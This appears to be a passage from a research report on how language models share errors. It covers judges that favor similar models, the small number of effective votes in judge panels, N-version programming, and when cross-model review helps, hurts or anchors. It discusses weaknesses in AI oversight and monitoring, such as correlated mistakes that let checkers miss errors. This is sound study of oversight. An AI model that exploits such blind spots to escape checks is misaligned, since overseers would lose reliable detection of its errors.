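The 60% figure covers only questions that both models missed, whereas the error correlation, ρ, measures how often they miss the same questions. Both matter when a reviewer answers a multiple-choice question itself and compares its answer with the draft's, because it will miss an error only if it gives the same wrong answer. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the reviewer will miss the error whenever both models are wrong.

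### Judges that resemble the model they judge

Shared mistakes also distort the scores that models give each other. If a model acting as a judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading, it will mark that answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially models from the judge's own company, and underrated more accurate models, whose right answers contradicted the judge's wrong ones.

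Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined the same effect with a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction is needed because two accurate models often agree simply by both being right. In a simplified version that counts only right and wrong, two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

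Nine judge models then marked written answers to 8,707 hard questions by 39 models, without an answer key. The more a model resembled the judge, the higher its marks (an average correlation of 0.84). Much of this correlation reflects real differences in quality, but after adjusting for each model's accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the questions, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. For example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%, but Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's written answers as correct and only 67% of Llama's.

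Models therefore grade the work of models that make similar mistakes leniently, though less so than their own. Using a judge from another company removes only part of this bias if the judge and the model it grades have similar knowledge and make similar mistakes. The evidence is correlational, and the judges were open models from 2024 with at most 72 billion parameters. Similarity had the largest effect on the smaller judges.

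### How many votes is a panel worth?

A panel of several models, like a pair, provides less information when its members make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this loss using nine models from seven families as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge decided, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two judges' errors (φ) was 0.391.

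The effective number of votes comes from a formula that survey statisticians use for samples of people who resemble each other. If k judges make errors with the same variance v, and each pair has correlation φ, their average error has variance v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average error of n independent judges has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

This panel of nine judges is worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Five such judges would be worth 1.95 votes, and a hundred would be worth 2.52. The number can't exceed 1/φ, about 2.56, however large the panel is.

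All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one item. On 29 of the 51 they also gave the same wrong answer, so the panel was wrong 9.1% of the time when it was unanimous, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Its majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a simulated 94% for independent judges. Better methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, on this and three other sets of questions.

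In this experiment, an "error" is an answer that differs from the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The annotators disagreed with each other on many items, so a model that differed from the majority was not always wrong. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and on a separate task with fixed correct answers it was worth 1.99.

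Kohli also estimated how many independent votes a panel of ten people would be worth, by drawing ten annotators' labels for each item. The estimate was 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three sets of questions, about twice the models' 2.2 to 2.5. By the same formula, the correlation between people's errors was roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison somewhat favours people because the annotators' majority label was treated as the correct answer. A misconception shared by most annotators would therefore not count as an error, but one shared by most models would.

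#### Why a low number of votes can be enough

The number of effective votes measures how much a panel's errors overlap, not how many errors it makes. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges, seven models with three prompts each, to check product information, such as whether a listing supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which gives the panel about 2.6 effective votes, hardly more than Kohli's. Yet the panel's majority vote was more accurate than any single judge, and an expert who audited 100 of its unanimous verdicts found none wrong.

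Finding no errors in 100 verdicts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, and the audit covered only verdicts that also matched the data's original label. The result still suggests a much lower rate of unanimous mistakes than Kohli's 9.1%. This is probably because the product text usually made the answer clear, so the judges had fewer mistakes to share. Both terms in the formula for two checkers shrink when the individual error rates do.

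#### When every model fails

Correlations between pairs of models also don't determine how often three or more fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of a set of questions, with no correlation between any two. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong on an eighth of the questions. But it could also be that, on every question, either exactly one model or all three are wrong. Each pair would still be uncorrelated, but all three would be wrong on a quarter of the questions.

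*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports results for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of models predicted that this would happen on only 2.3%. A simple explanation is that all the models fail on the same few questions, while their errors on the rest are nearly independent. Suppose every model fails on the same 5% of questions, and each also misses its own random 20% of the others. Two models then both fail on 8.8% of questions, five all fail on 5.03%, and adding more models can't bring the figure below 5%. Voting, or any other way of choosing among the models' answers, can't produce a correct answer when all of them are wrong.

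Models may have answered some of the 17 problems correctly. A program marked the answers by comparing them with a key, so it could have marked a correct answer wrong if the key was faulty or the answer was in an unexpected form. This seems plausible because the best single score, 83.6%, is low for models of this strength.

The form of the question matters too. At least one model answered each of 79 graduate-level science questions correctly when they were multiple choice. When Chen removed the options and asked for free answers, there were 10 questions that every model missed. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually pick the right answer by luck. Multiple-choice tests, which supply most of the evidence on error correlation, may therefore understate how often every model fails in ordinary writing. But free answers can be wrong in many different ways, which is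 less dangerous than identical errors because a reader who compares the answers may notice the disagreement.

### Does another model family help?

The usual advice is to choose a checker from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this advice with 15 open-weight models from five families and five sets of true and false claims. They took each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no answer and from a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the verdict from the model's internal activity. They report the effect of family for the probes.

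With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Both models accepted the same false claim almost as often in different-family pairs (8.9% of false claims) as in same-family pairs (9.8%). With a second type of probe, the correlation was again lower for different-family pairs (0.35, compared with 0.42), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was slightly higher (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

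Little changed because about half of the joint errors came from the first term in the formula for two checkers, p₁p₂, which depends only on how often each checker is wrong. Among families with more than one model in the study, and with the first type of probe, the correlation term fell from 4.9% to 3.8% while the first term stayed near 5%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from the same family. Picking a less accurate model for the sake of diversity may reduce the correlation term but increase the first term by more.

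Gorbett and colleagues compared models' written answers with probes that read the models' internal activity. After they matched the rate of yes answers between the two methods, joint false acceptance was 13.3% with written answers and 9.1% with probes. The improvement came almost entirely from the probes' higher accuracy. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers (0.28 and 0.25).

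Kohli's panel gave a similar result. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of judges from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. But the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's worth to 1.93 votes.

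A different design doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models from the autumn of 2026 with Jev, a system that assigns a probability to each permitted answer and writes no text. Both scored essays, chatbot replies and other work against written criteria. When Jev was most confident but disagreed with the human label, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent.

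The human label is most likely to be odd when a system is very sure and still "wrong". On most of the graded scales, Jev and the language models all gave lower scores than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch's related explanation is that the human raters may have followed conventions the written criteria never mentioned. If so, the shared error would come from missing information, and a third kind of judge with the same criteria would probably repeat it.

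### Shared errors that leave no contradiction

Contradictions can sometimes show, without an answer key, that two models have made the same mistake. The claims "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" cannot both be true, so a model that accepts both has made a mistake. If two models each accept both claims, they share a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues count these cases to get a guaranteed minimum for how often two models accept the same false claim.

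Asking models about both a claim and its opposite exposes an error when they accept both, but not when they are consistently wrong. If two models wrongly say that 61 is larger than another number and deny that it is smaller, their answers are as consistent as those of two models that are right. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of opposite claims, each with one true and one false claim. If both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and both also accept the true claim in 6 of those, the contradictions reveal 6 shared errors. No further analysis of the answers can find the other 4, because the same answers could have come from models that were right.

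In the experiments, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, depending on the set of claims and after correcting for a general tendency to say yes. For the probes, the range was 5% to 77%. The probes had learned from both claims in each pair, which taught them to be consistent, and when a checker rarely contradicts itself, contradictions reveal few of its errors. On the three harder sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models' answers both accepted were false, but contradictions could prove a false share of only 2% to 11%.

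The models gave single-word verdicts, with reasoning switched off, on claims from fixed collections, so the percentages may not apply to a reviewer that thinks at length about a draft. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors could overlap more when one model checks text another has written, but they did not test this.

### The precedent from software engineering

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions side by side and uses the majority's output. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 similarly compared two separately written programs. The expected gain in reliability depended on the assumption that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

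*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 test cases, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs.

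Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected by chance from their individual failure rates. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults are easy to recognise. To test whether three points lie on a line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. The shared faults that the researchers had analysed by then all involved versions from both universities, so having the same teacher can't explain them.

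Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating it. For the one program it tested, the original paper rejected the assumption that versions fail independently, but it did not claim that using several versions is useless.

#### The rerun with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave AI coding agents the same specification. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

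Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. If the errors had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452 failed about 416 times on average, slightly more than the average single program, so voting gave them almost no protection from shared faults.

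Ron and colleagues traced many of the models' shared failures to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. Knight and Leveson had thought none of their students' shared faults came from such passages. Both may be right, since a passage that seems clear to a student may still mislead a model.

#### Shared difficulty

Why would people who never spoke to each other make the same mistake? Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out an answer, which needs no contact between the programmers at all. In the notation of *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

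average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate of joint failures we would expect if the models failed independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty produces extra joint failures.

Suppose two programs fail independently on any particular input, but 99% of inputs are easy, with a failure chance of 0.1%, and 1% are hard, with a failure chance of 40%. The average program then fails on about 0.5% of inputs. If failures were also independent across the whole set of inputs, both programs would fail on 0.0025% of them. Instead, both fail on 0.16%, about 64 times as many. The error correlation is about 0.32, close to the values measured for language models.

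The same reasoning shows when a second source would help most. Suppose an input has difficulty θ_A for programs of type A and θ_B for programs of type B. The rate at which both fail is the average of θ_A times the average of θ_B, plus the covariance of the two. The extra failures from the covariance disappear if the inputs that are hard for one type are no harder than usual for the other. Small changes may not achieve this. In a follow-up study of the student programs, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce correlated failures.

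### Why models err alike

Shared difficulty describes the overlap between language models' mistakes well, but it doesn't explain why the same questions are hard for all of them. Kohli tested one possible explanation, that the models struggle where people do. Difficulty for people, measured by how much the annotators disagreed, explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main set of questions, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items. So the models seem to find some of the same questions hard even when people don't.

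Models probably share mistakes because they are trained in similar ways. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so a falsehood that is common in that text can reach all of them. They also use similar methods to turn a raw model into an assistant. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes grow more alike as models become more accurate, and that this trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in raw ones. Their preliminary tests also suggest that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models differ.

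Part of the link between accuracy and shared errors may come from mistakes in the tests' answer keys. Suppose 2% of a test's answers are wrong in the key, and the models' real errors are independent. Two models that each really miss 20% of the questions will both be marked wrong on about 6%, and the faulty key causes a third of those cases. For two models that really miss 4%, it causes about 93%. So as models improve, a larger fraction of the "errors" they share are right answers marked wrong. Faulty keys can't explain the whole trend, because Goel and colleagues saw it on a test where even Llama-3.1-70B got only about half the questions right. Still, when very accurate models have highly correlated errors, the questions themselves need checking.

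In the data of Kim and colleagues, company, accuracy and the other recorded features explain between 34% and 61% of the variation between pairs of models, which leaves much unexplained. None of these studies changed a single ingredient of training and measured the effect on the overlap. Goel and colleagues point out that properly testing how similarity affects AI checks would require making a model less similar to the others without making it less capable, which is an unsolved problem.

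## When does review by a different model help?

Review by a different model helps most when the reviewer is about as capable as the generator, catches errors the generator misses, and leaves correct work alone. A much stronger model would usually do better by answering the question itself, and a much weaker one often makes the answer worse. Even a well-matched reviewer tends to follow the draft, so it can be better to have both models answer separately and then choose between the answers.

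### Review compared with the stronger model alone

Zhang and Shrestha tested 12 open-weight models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, on 2,500 mathematics problems, 2,500 knowledge questions, 832 programming tasks and 901 reasoning questions. They used programs to grade all the answers. In each of 48 pairs, both models first answered every question alone, then reviewed each other's full answers, giving 96 review directions. The researchers warned the reviewer in the prompt that the proposed solution could be wrong, and told it to keep a correct solution and repair a faulty one.

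Review can look helpful or harmful depending on which model's solo accuracy is the baseline. In one mathematics test, Llama-3.1-8B solved 40.9% of the problems alone, and review by Qwen3-8B raised accuracy by 33.2 points, to about 74%. But Qwen3-8B solved 80.6% alone, 6.4 points more than when it reviewed Llama's answers.

The table counts the outcomes for all 96 directions. A difference counts only if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

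| Accuracy after review | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Below the generator | 1 | 22 |
| No clear difference from the generator | 5 | 18 |
| Above the generator but below the stronger model | 22 | – |
| Above the generator and level with the stronger model | 19 | – |
| Above the stronger model | 1 | 8 |

When the weaker model reviews, the generator is the stronger model, so two of the outcomes can't occur. Review beat the stronger model in only 9 directions, all on mathematics or knowledge questions. When the stronger model reviewed, review improved on the generator in 42 of 48 directions, but improved on the reviewer working alone in only one.

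The next table sorts 100 questions by which model could answer them alone, to show where review gains or loses accuracy. The figures are for an average pair of models and give the four subjects equal weight.

| Who is right alone | Questions | Still or newly right when the stronger model reviews | Still or newly right when the weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 42.3 | 40.4 | 40.4 |
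| Only the stronger model | 18.2 | 8.4 | 15.7 |
| Only the weaker model | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| Neither model | 32.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Total right | | 57.5 | 58.9 |

The stronger model alone gets 60.5 questions right, including 42.3 that the weaker model also gets right and 18.2 that only the stronger model does. As a reviewer, it solves 2.9 that neither model could solve alone and keeps 5.8 that only the weaker model could. But it loses 9.8 of the 18.2 that only it could answer, and it ends about 3 points below its unaided score.

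The same table shows where the gain over the generator comes from. The weaker model alone gets 49.9 questions right, and review by the stronger model adds 7.6. Most of that gain comes from the 8.4 questions the reviewer could have answered correctly without a draft. Zhang and Shrestha call this capability transfer, to distinguish it from verification, which would add accuracy beyond either model alone. Both terms describe only the results. The reviewer may have reached some of those 8.4 answers by carefully checking the draft, but it would also have answered those questions correctly if asked directly.

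### Anchoring to the draft

A model can get a problem wrong after reading a draft even when it gets the same problem right without one. In one of Zhang and Shrestha's examples, the task is to count the natural numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. Only squares of primes have exactly three, and 31² is 961, so the answer is the number of primes up to 31, which is 11. Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote the draft, counted only the primes below 31 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 when it worked alone. When it reviewed Llama's draft, it correctly wrote that the primes could go up to and including 31, but then listed them only up to 29, as Llama had, and answered 10.

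Reviewers often anchored on the generator's wrong answer. On questions that the reviewer got right alone and the generator got wrong, the reviewed answer was right 40% of the time when the stronger model reviewed and 17% when the weaker one did, averaged over the directions. (The table's 8.4 out of 18.2 is higher, at 46%, because pairs far apart in ability have more of these questions and their stronger reviewers keep more of their own answers.) When a reviewer lost its right answer, it adopted the generator's wrong one in 53% of cases if it was the stronger model and 65% if it was the weaker one.

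A model could lose some right answers just by trying a problem again, so Zhang and Shrestha ran a control in which the reviewer saw its own answer instead of the other model's. Qwen3-8B had solved 254 problems that Ministral-8B had missed. It kept 253 of those answers when it reviewed its own work, but only 157 when it reviewed Ministral's. Ministral had solved 22 problems that Qwen had missed, and it kept all 22 answers when reviewing its own work but none when reviewing Qwen's. So the losses come from seeing another model's wrong answer. The control results are also another reason to be wary of self-review, since a reviewer that keeps whatever answer it sees will keep its own mistakes.

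Reviewers abandoned their own answers more often when their unaided solution had been long, which probably means the question was hard for them. The length and apparent confidence of the generator's answer had no detectable effect.

Most of these runs had the models' extended reasoning switched off, which limits what they show about current systems. On 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B solved 482 alone with reasoning on, compared with 414 without it. Review still lowered its score by about 3 points. With reasoning on, it mostly stopped following the weaker Llama model, keeping 93% of the right answers that only it had, up from 77%. But it continued to follow the stronger Qwen3-32B. Of the 64 problems that Qwen3-8B had solved and Qwen3-32B had not, it got 21 wrong after review, and in 14 of those it switched to Qwen3-32B's wrong answer. When both models in a pair used reasoning, they solved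 96% to 98% of the problems alone, which left too little room to measure any benefit from review. Zhang and Shrestha did not test closed frontier models or tasks without a checkable answer.

### Headroom and the choice between two answers

A second model can add accuracy only where the stronger model is wrong. The headroom of a pair is the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right, which is also what a perfect choice between the two separate answers would add to the stronger model's accuracy. Write s for the share that only the stronger model gets right and h for the headroom. The capability gap is s − h, and the share of questions on which exactly one model is right is s + h. Therefore

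headroom = (share on which exactly one model is right − capability gap) / 2

The average pair has a headroom of (25.7 − 10.7)/2, or 7.5 points. Pairs close in ability usually have more. Two Llama models only 1.3 points apart in mathematics had a headroom of 10.4 points, while Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, 39.6 points apart, had 1.2. For the second pair, choosing perfectly between the two answers could have raised Qwen's score only from 80.6% to 81.8%.

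Review makes the reviewer's answers more like the generator's, so most of the potential accuracy gain from using two models is lost rather than achieved. Even picking the better of the draft and the reviewed answer on every question would beat the stronger model alone by only 0.6 points when the stronger model reviewed, and by 2.8 points when the weaker one did.

A selector avoids this problem because neither model sees the other's answer. For each pair of models, Zhang and Shrestha trained a small statistical classifier to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. The classifier uses features such as the length of the answers, whether they agree, and how much probability each model assigned to the words it wrote. The selector picks the weaker model's answer only when that answer looks more likely to be right.

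| Use of the second model | Cost relative to the stronger model alone | Accuracy relative to the stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model reviews weaker | 2.8 times | −3.0 points |
| Weaker model reviews stronger | 2.6 times | −1.6 points |
| Selector | 1.9 times | +1.2 points |

The selector and review both make two model calls, but the selector costs less because neither model has to read the other's full answer. It cost 31% less than review by the stronger model and 18% less than review by the weaker one. If written words count four times as much as words read, which is closer to how providers charge, the savings shrink to 11% and 2%. The selector's accuracy advantage stays at 4.2 and 2.7 points. Because a selector only picks one of the two answers, it can't introduce an error when both are correct or fix one when both are wrong.

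The 1.2-point gain is about 15% of the headroom, which is small for nearly twice the cost. The gain was clearly positive in 19 of the 48 pairs and clearly negative in none. A better judge can produce a larger gain. Jev, the system that returns probabilities instead of text, read both answers and chose between them, which raised accuracy to 4.1 points above the stronger model's for an added $0.04 to $0.21 per 1,000 questions.

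Most chatbot users can't set up the selector. It learned from 1,000 questions with known answers for each pair of models in mathematics and knowledge, and it needs access to the models' word probabilities. A simpler rule picks the answer whose words had the higher average log-probability. It needs no known answers, but it scored 3.7 points below the stronger model alone. Zhang and Shrestha point out that finding out which model is stronger also requires questions with known answers. But someone who has them and wants a simple solution can just use the stronger model.

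### Answering before reading the draft

If anchoring is the problem, an obvious remedy is to have the reviewer commit to its own answer before it considers the draft. Zhang and Shrestha tried this in four directions. They prompted the reviewer to solve the question, state its answer, and only then compare that answer with the draft. They also removed the earlier instruction to keep a correct solution.

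Asking reviewers to commit to their own answer before comparing it with the draft didn't help. They kept 55% of the right answers that they had found alone and the draft lacked, compared with 61% under the ordinary prompt. The comparison itself rarely failed, since reviewers who had committed to a right answer when the draft was wrong gave a right final answer in 143 of 144 cases. The losses came earlier, when reviewers solved the question with the draft already in the prompt. They often committed to a different answer from the one they gave without a draft, and in 270 of those 479 cases the new answer matched the draft's. In mathematics, reviewers also often didn't commit to an answer first, so the test there was incomplete.

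The reviewer can first answer the question in a separate call, without seeing the draft, and then see both answers in another call. Zhang and Shrestha tested this too, on mathematics and knowledge questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. The table gives the percentage right, and the ranges cover the two orders in which the answers could appear.

| Method | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
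|---|---|---|
| Stronger model alone | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| Ordinary review | 56.4 | 70.8 |
| Reviewer compares its earlier answer with the draft | 74.2–75.2 | 57.7–62.0 |
| Selector | 79.4 | 79.4 |

Having a stronger reviewer first write its own answer, separately from the draft, raises accuracy by about 18 points over ordinary review and slightly above the stronger model alone. The same step makes a weaker reviewer less accurate, because it now relies too much on its own earlier answer instead of the draft, and often returns to that answer when the answer is wrong. In both cases the selector did better with one fewer model call.

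Answering first doesn't protect a model from outside pressure either. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them six made-up answers attributed to peers. When three of the six answers were correct, the models abandoned 15.6% of their own correct answers. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9%. Six correct answers had a much smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

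Qu and colleagues note that part of that difference arises because the questions a model gets wrong are harder for it. Six people agreeing without giving reasons also exert a different kind of pressure than one worked solution does. The models varied widely as well. When peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4% of its right answers and Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5%. Still, both experiments suggest that forming answers separately helps only if the final choice is also resistant to anchoring.

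### Who should review whom?

A weaker reviewer can improve a stronger model's work when the two are close in ability, but it doesn't always do so. In seven of Zhang and Shrestha's nine successful directions, a weaker model reviewed one that was at most 7 points better. But of the 26 directions in which a weaker model reviewed one less than 8 points better, seven clearly raised accuracy and seven clearly lowered it.

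The successful reviewers had only slightly more headroom than the harmful ones, and they were no better at contributing their own right answers. They used 23% of the right answers that only they had, compared with 25% for the harmful reviewers. But they kept 92% of the right answers that only the generator had, while the harmful reviewers kept 72%. With a strong generator, the break rate determines whether review helps. As the generator's lead over the reviewer grows, there are more questions that only the generator can answer, so more right answers are at risk. Of the 13 reviewers that were 14 or more points behind their generator, ten did clear harm. In the worst case Zhang and Shrestha single out, Llama-3.2-3B lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on programming tasks by 12 points.

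#### Claude and Codex

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two much stronger models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Both used a high reasoning setting on 116 programming problems of medium and high difficulty. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft program, could not run any code, and had to return a final program. Hidden tests then determined whether that program worked.

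| Writer and reviewer | Problems solved | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts broken | Cost per problem | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 83 (71.6%) | – | – | $0.19 | 39 s |
| Codex writes, Codex reviews | 98 (84.5%) | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) | $0.31 | 68 s |
| Codex writes, Claude reviews | 104 (89.7%) | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) | $0.44 | 112 s |
| Claude alone | 106 (91.4%) | – | – | $0.23 | 86 s |
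| Claude writes, Claude reviews | 106 (91.4%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude writes, Codex reviews | 96 (82.8%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) | $0.38 | 118 s |

Claude's review raised Codex's score by 18.1 points, while Codex's review lowered Claude's by 8.6. Claude fixed 79% of the wrong drafts it reviewed and broke 6% of the right ones. At those rates, review raises accuracy as long as fewer than about 93% of the drafts are right (0.79/0.85), and only 71.6% of Codex's were. Codex fixed 30% of wrong drafts and broke 12% of right ones, so its review helps only when fewer than about 71% are right, and 91.4% of Claude's were. To break even on Claude's drafts, Codex's fix rate would have had to be 10.6 times its break rate, but it was only 2.4 times as high.

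On Claude's drafts, the two reviewers each fixed three of ten programs and differed only in how many they broke. In the cases that Xiang and colleagues read by hand, harmful reviews often discarded a working approach. For example, Codex took a correct solution that found medians by keeping a sorted list and rewrote it with a different data structure, and the new version failed. Helpful reviews tended to repair one fault and leave the rest of the program alone. The prompt required a complete program every time, so Xiang and colleagues suggest having the reviewer first decide whether to intervene.

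Using a different model as the reviewer accounts for less than a third of the 18.1-point gain. Codex gained 12.9 points by reviewing its own drafts, and having Claude review them instead added only six more solved problems. One of Claude's fixes only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test program from reading a solution. Codex also spent less than half as long as Claude on a first draft, which may have left more mistakes to catch in review.

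Here too, the stronger model did slightly better alone. Claude solved two more problems by itself than when reviewing Codex, at about half the cost. If Codex must be the writer, each additional problem solved costs about $1.40 with Claude as reviewer and $0.95 with Codex reviewing itself. The two cross-model arrangements solved 104 and 96 problems, a difference that could be due to chance (corrected p = 0.14). The harm and the benefit are clearer when each arrangement is compared with its writer working alone. The experiment covers one pair of models and short, self-contained problems.

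GitHub (2026) already offers this kind of review in its Copilot command-line tool. A reviewer called Rubber Duck uses a GPT model to check Claude's work and a Claude model to check GPT's. It lists a few concerns, and the first model decides what to change. In GitHub's own test on large software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. The pair therefore still did worse than Opus, which was also available. GitHub gave no score for GPT-5.4 alone, so the test can't show whether the pair did better than GPT-5.4 would have by itself.

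### Rejecting instead of rewriting

A reviewer that only approves or rejects can't replace a right answer with its own wrong one. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied a procedure where the generator keeps producing answers until the reviewer approves one. They ran 37 models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families on nine tests, ranging from Sudoku to graduate-level science.

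Let a be the generator's accuracy, r the share of right answers that the reviewer approves, and w the share of wrong answers that it approves. The accuracy of the approved answers is then

approved answers that are right = ar / (ar + (1 − a)w)

Suppose the generator is right 60% of the time and the reviewer approves 90% of right answers. If the reviewer also approves 70% of wrong answers, about 66% of the answers it approves are right. If it approves only 30% of wrong answers, about 82% are right. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how often the reviewer detects the generator's particular mistakes.

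Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the reviewer came from a different model family and the smallest when a model reviewed itself. The gains were also smaller when the two models' answers were more alike. More accurate models were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to approve wrong answers from other families. Models trained to reason gained especially little from reviewing their own answers, possibly because they had already checked their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

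These gains are measured against the generator alone, so some of the advantage may have come from pairing weak generators with strong reviewers. The formula also gives only the maximum gain, since rejecting a wrong answer won't help if the generator produces the same one every time. Still, in tests with up to ten attempts, pairs with a higher calculated gain tended to have a higher actual gain.

In Tanveer's experiment with olympiad problems, the outside reviewer made far fewer wrong rejections than the generator reviewing itself. Both approaches used a similar number of tokens per additional correct answer, roughly 24,000 and 26,000. But a low break rate is useful only if the reviewer can also recognise errors. Tanveer tried another reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. It rejected no correct answers, but only because it approved nearly everything. Its reviews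 doubled the number of tokens used and changed none of the 100 final answers.

### Finding different errors

When the reviewer only lists errors, using two models can help because each may find errors the other misses, and nobody has to choose between their answers. Song tested this with the 30 pieces of work, written by Claude Opus 4.6, that contain 150 planted errors. In one review each, a fresh session of Claude found 56 of the errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Both saw the work but not the original request. They found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh sessions of Claude together found 64, or 42.7%, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 after correction).

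But a single GPT-5.4 review had also found 64, so the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. A fairer comparison replaces the Claude review with a second one by GPT-5.4. With one piece excluded because a review of it had failed, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of 4.1 percentage points could be due to chance (confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). Claude and GPT-5.4 also found the same errors more often than they would have if their detections were independent. At the same individual detection rates, independent reviewers would have found about 96 errors together instead of 85.

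The kind of work seemed to matter. The table gives F1 scores.

| Type of work | Claude, work only | GPT-5.4, work only | GPT-5.4, work and request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7 | 29.8 | 37.2 |
| Technical tutorials | 24.5 | 40.7 | 42.1 |
| Presentation scripts | 20.7 | 25.8 | 15.4 |

Claude did better on code and GPT-5.4 on tutorials. On tutorials, all six combinations of outside model and prompt beat all four forms of same-model review. When GPT-5.4 saw the request, it found more of the errors in code than Claude did (40.0% compared with 36.7%), but a larger share of GPT-5.4's reports were false alarms.

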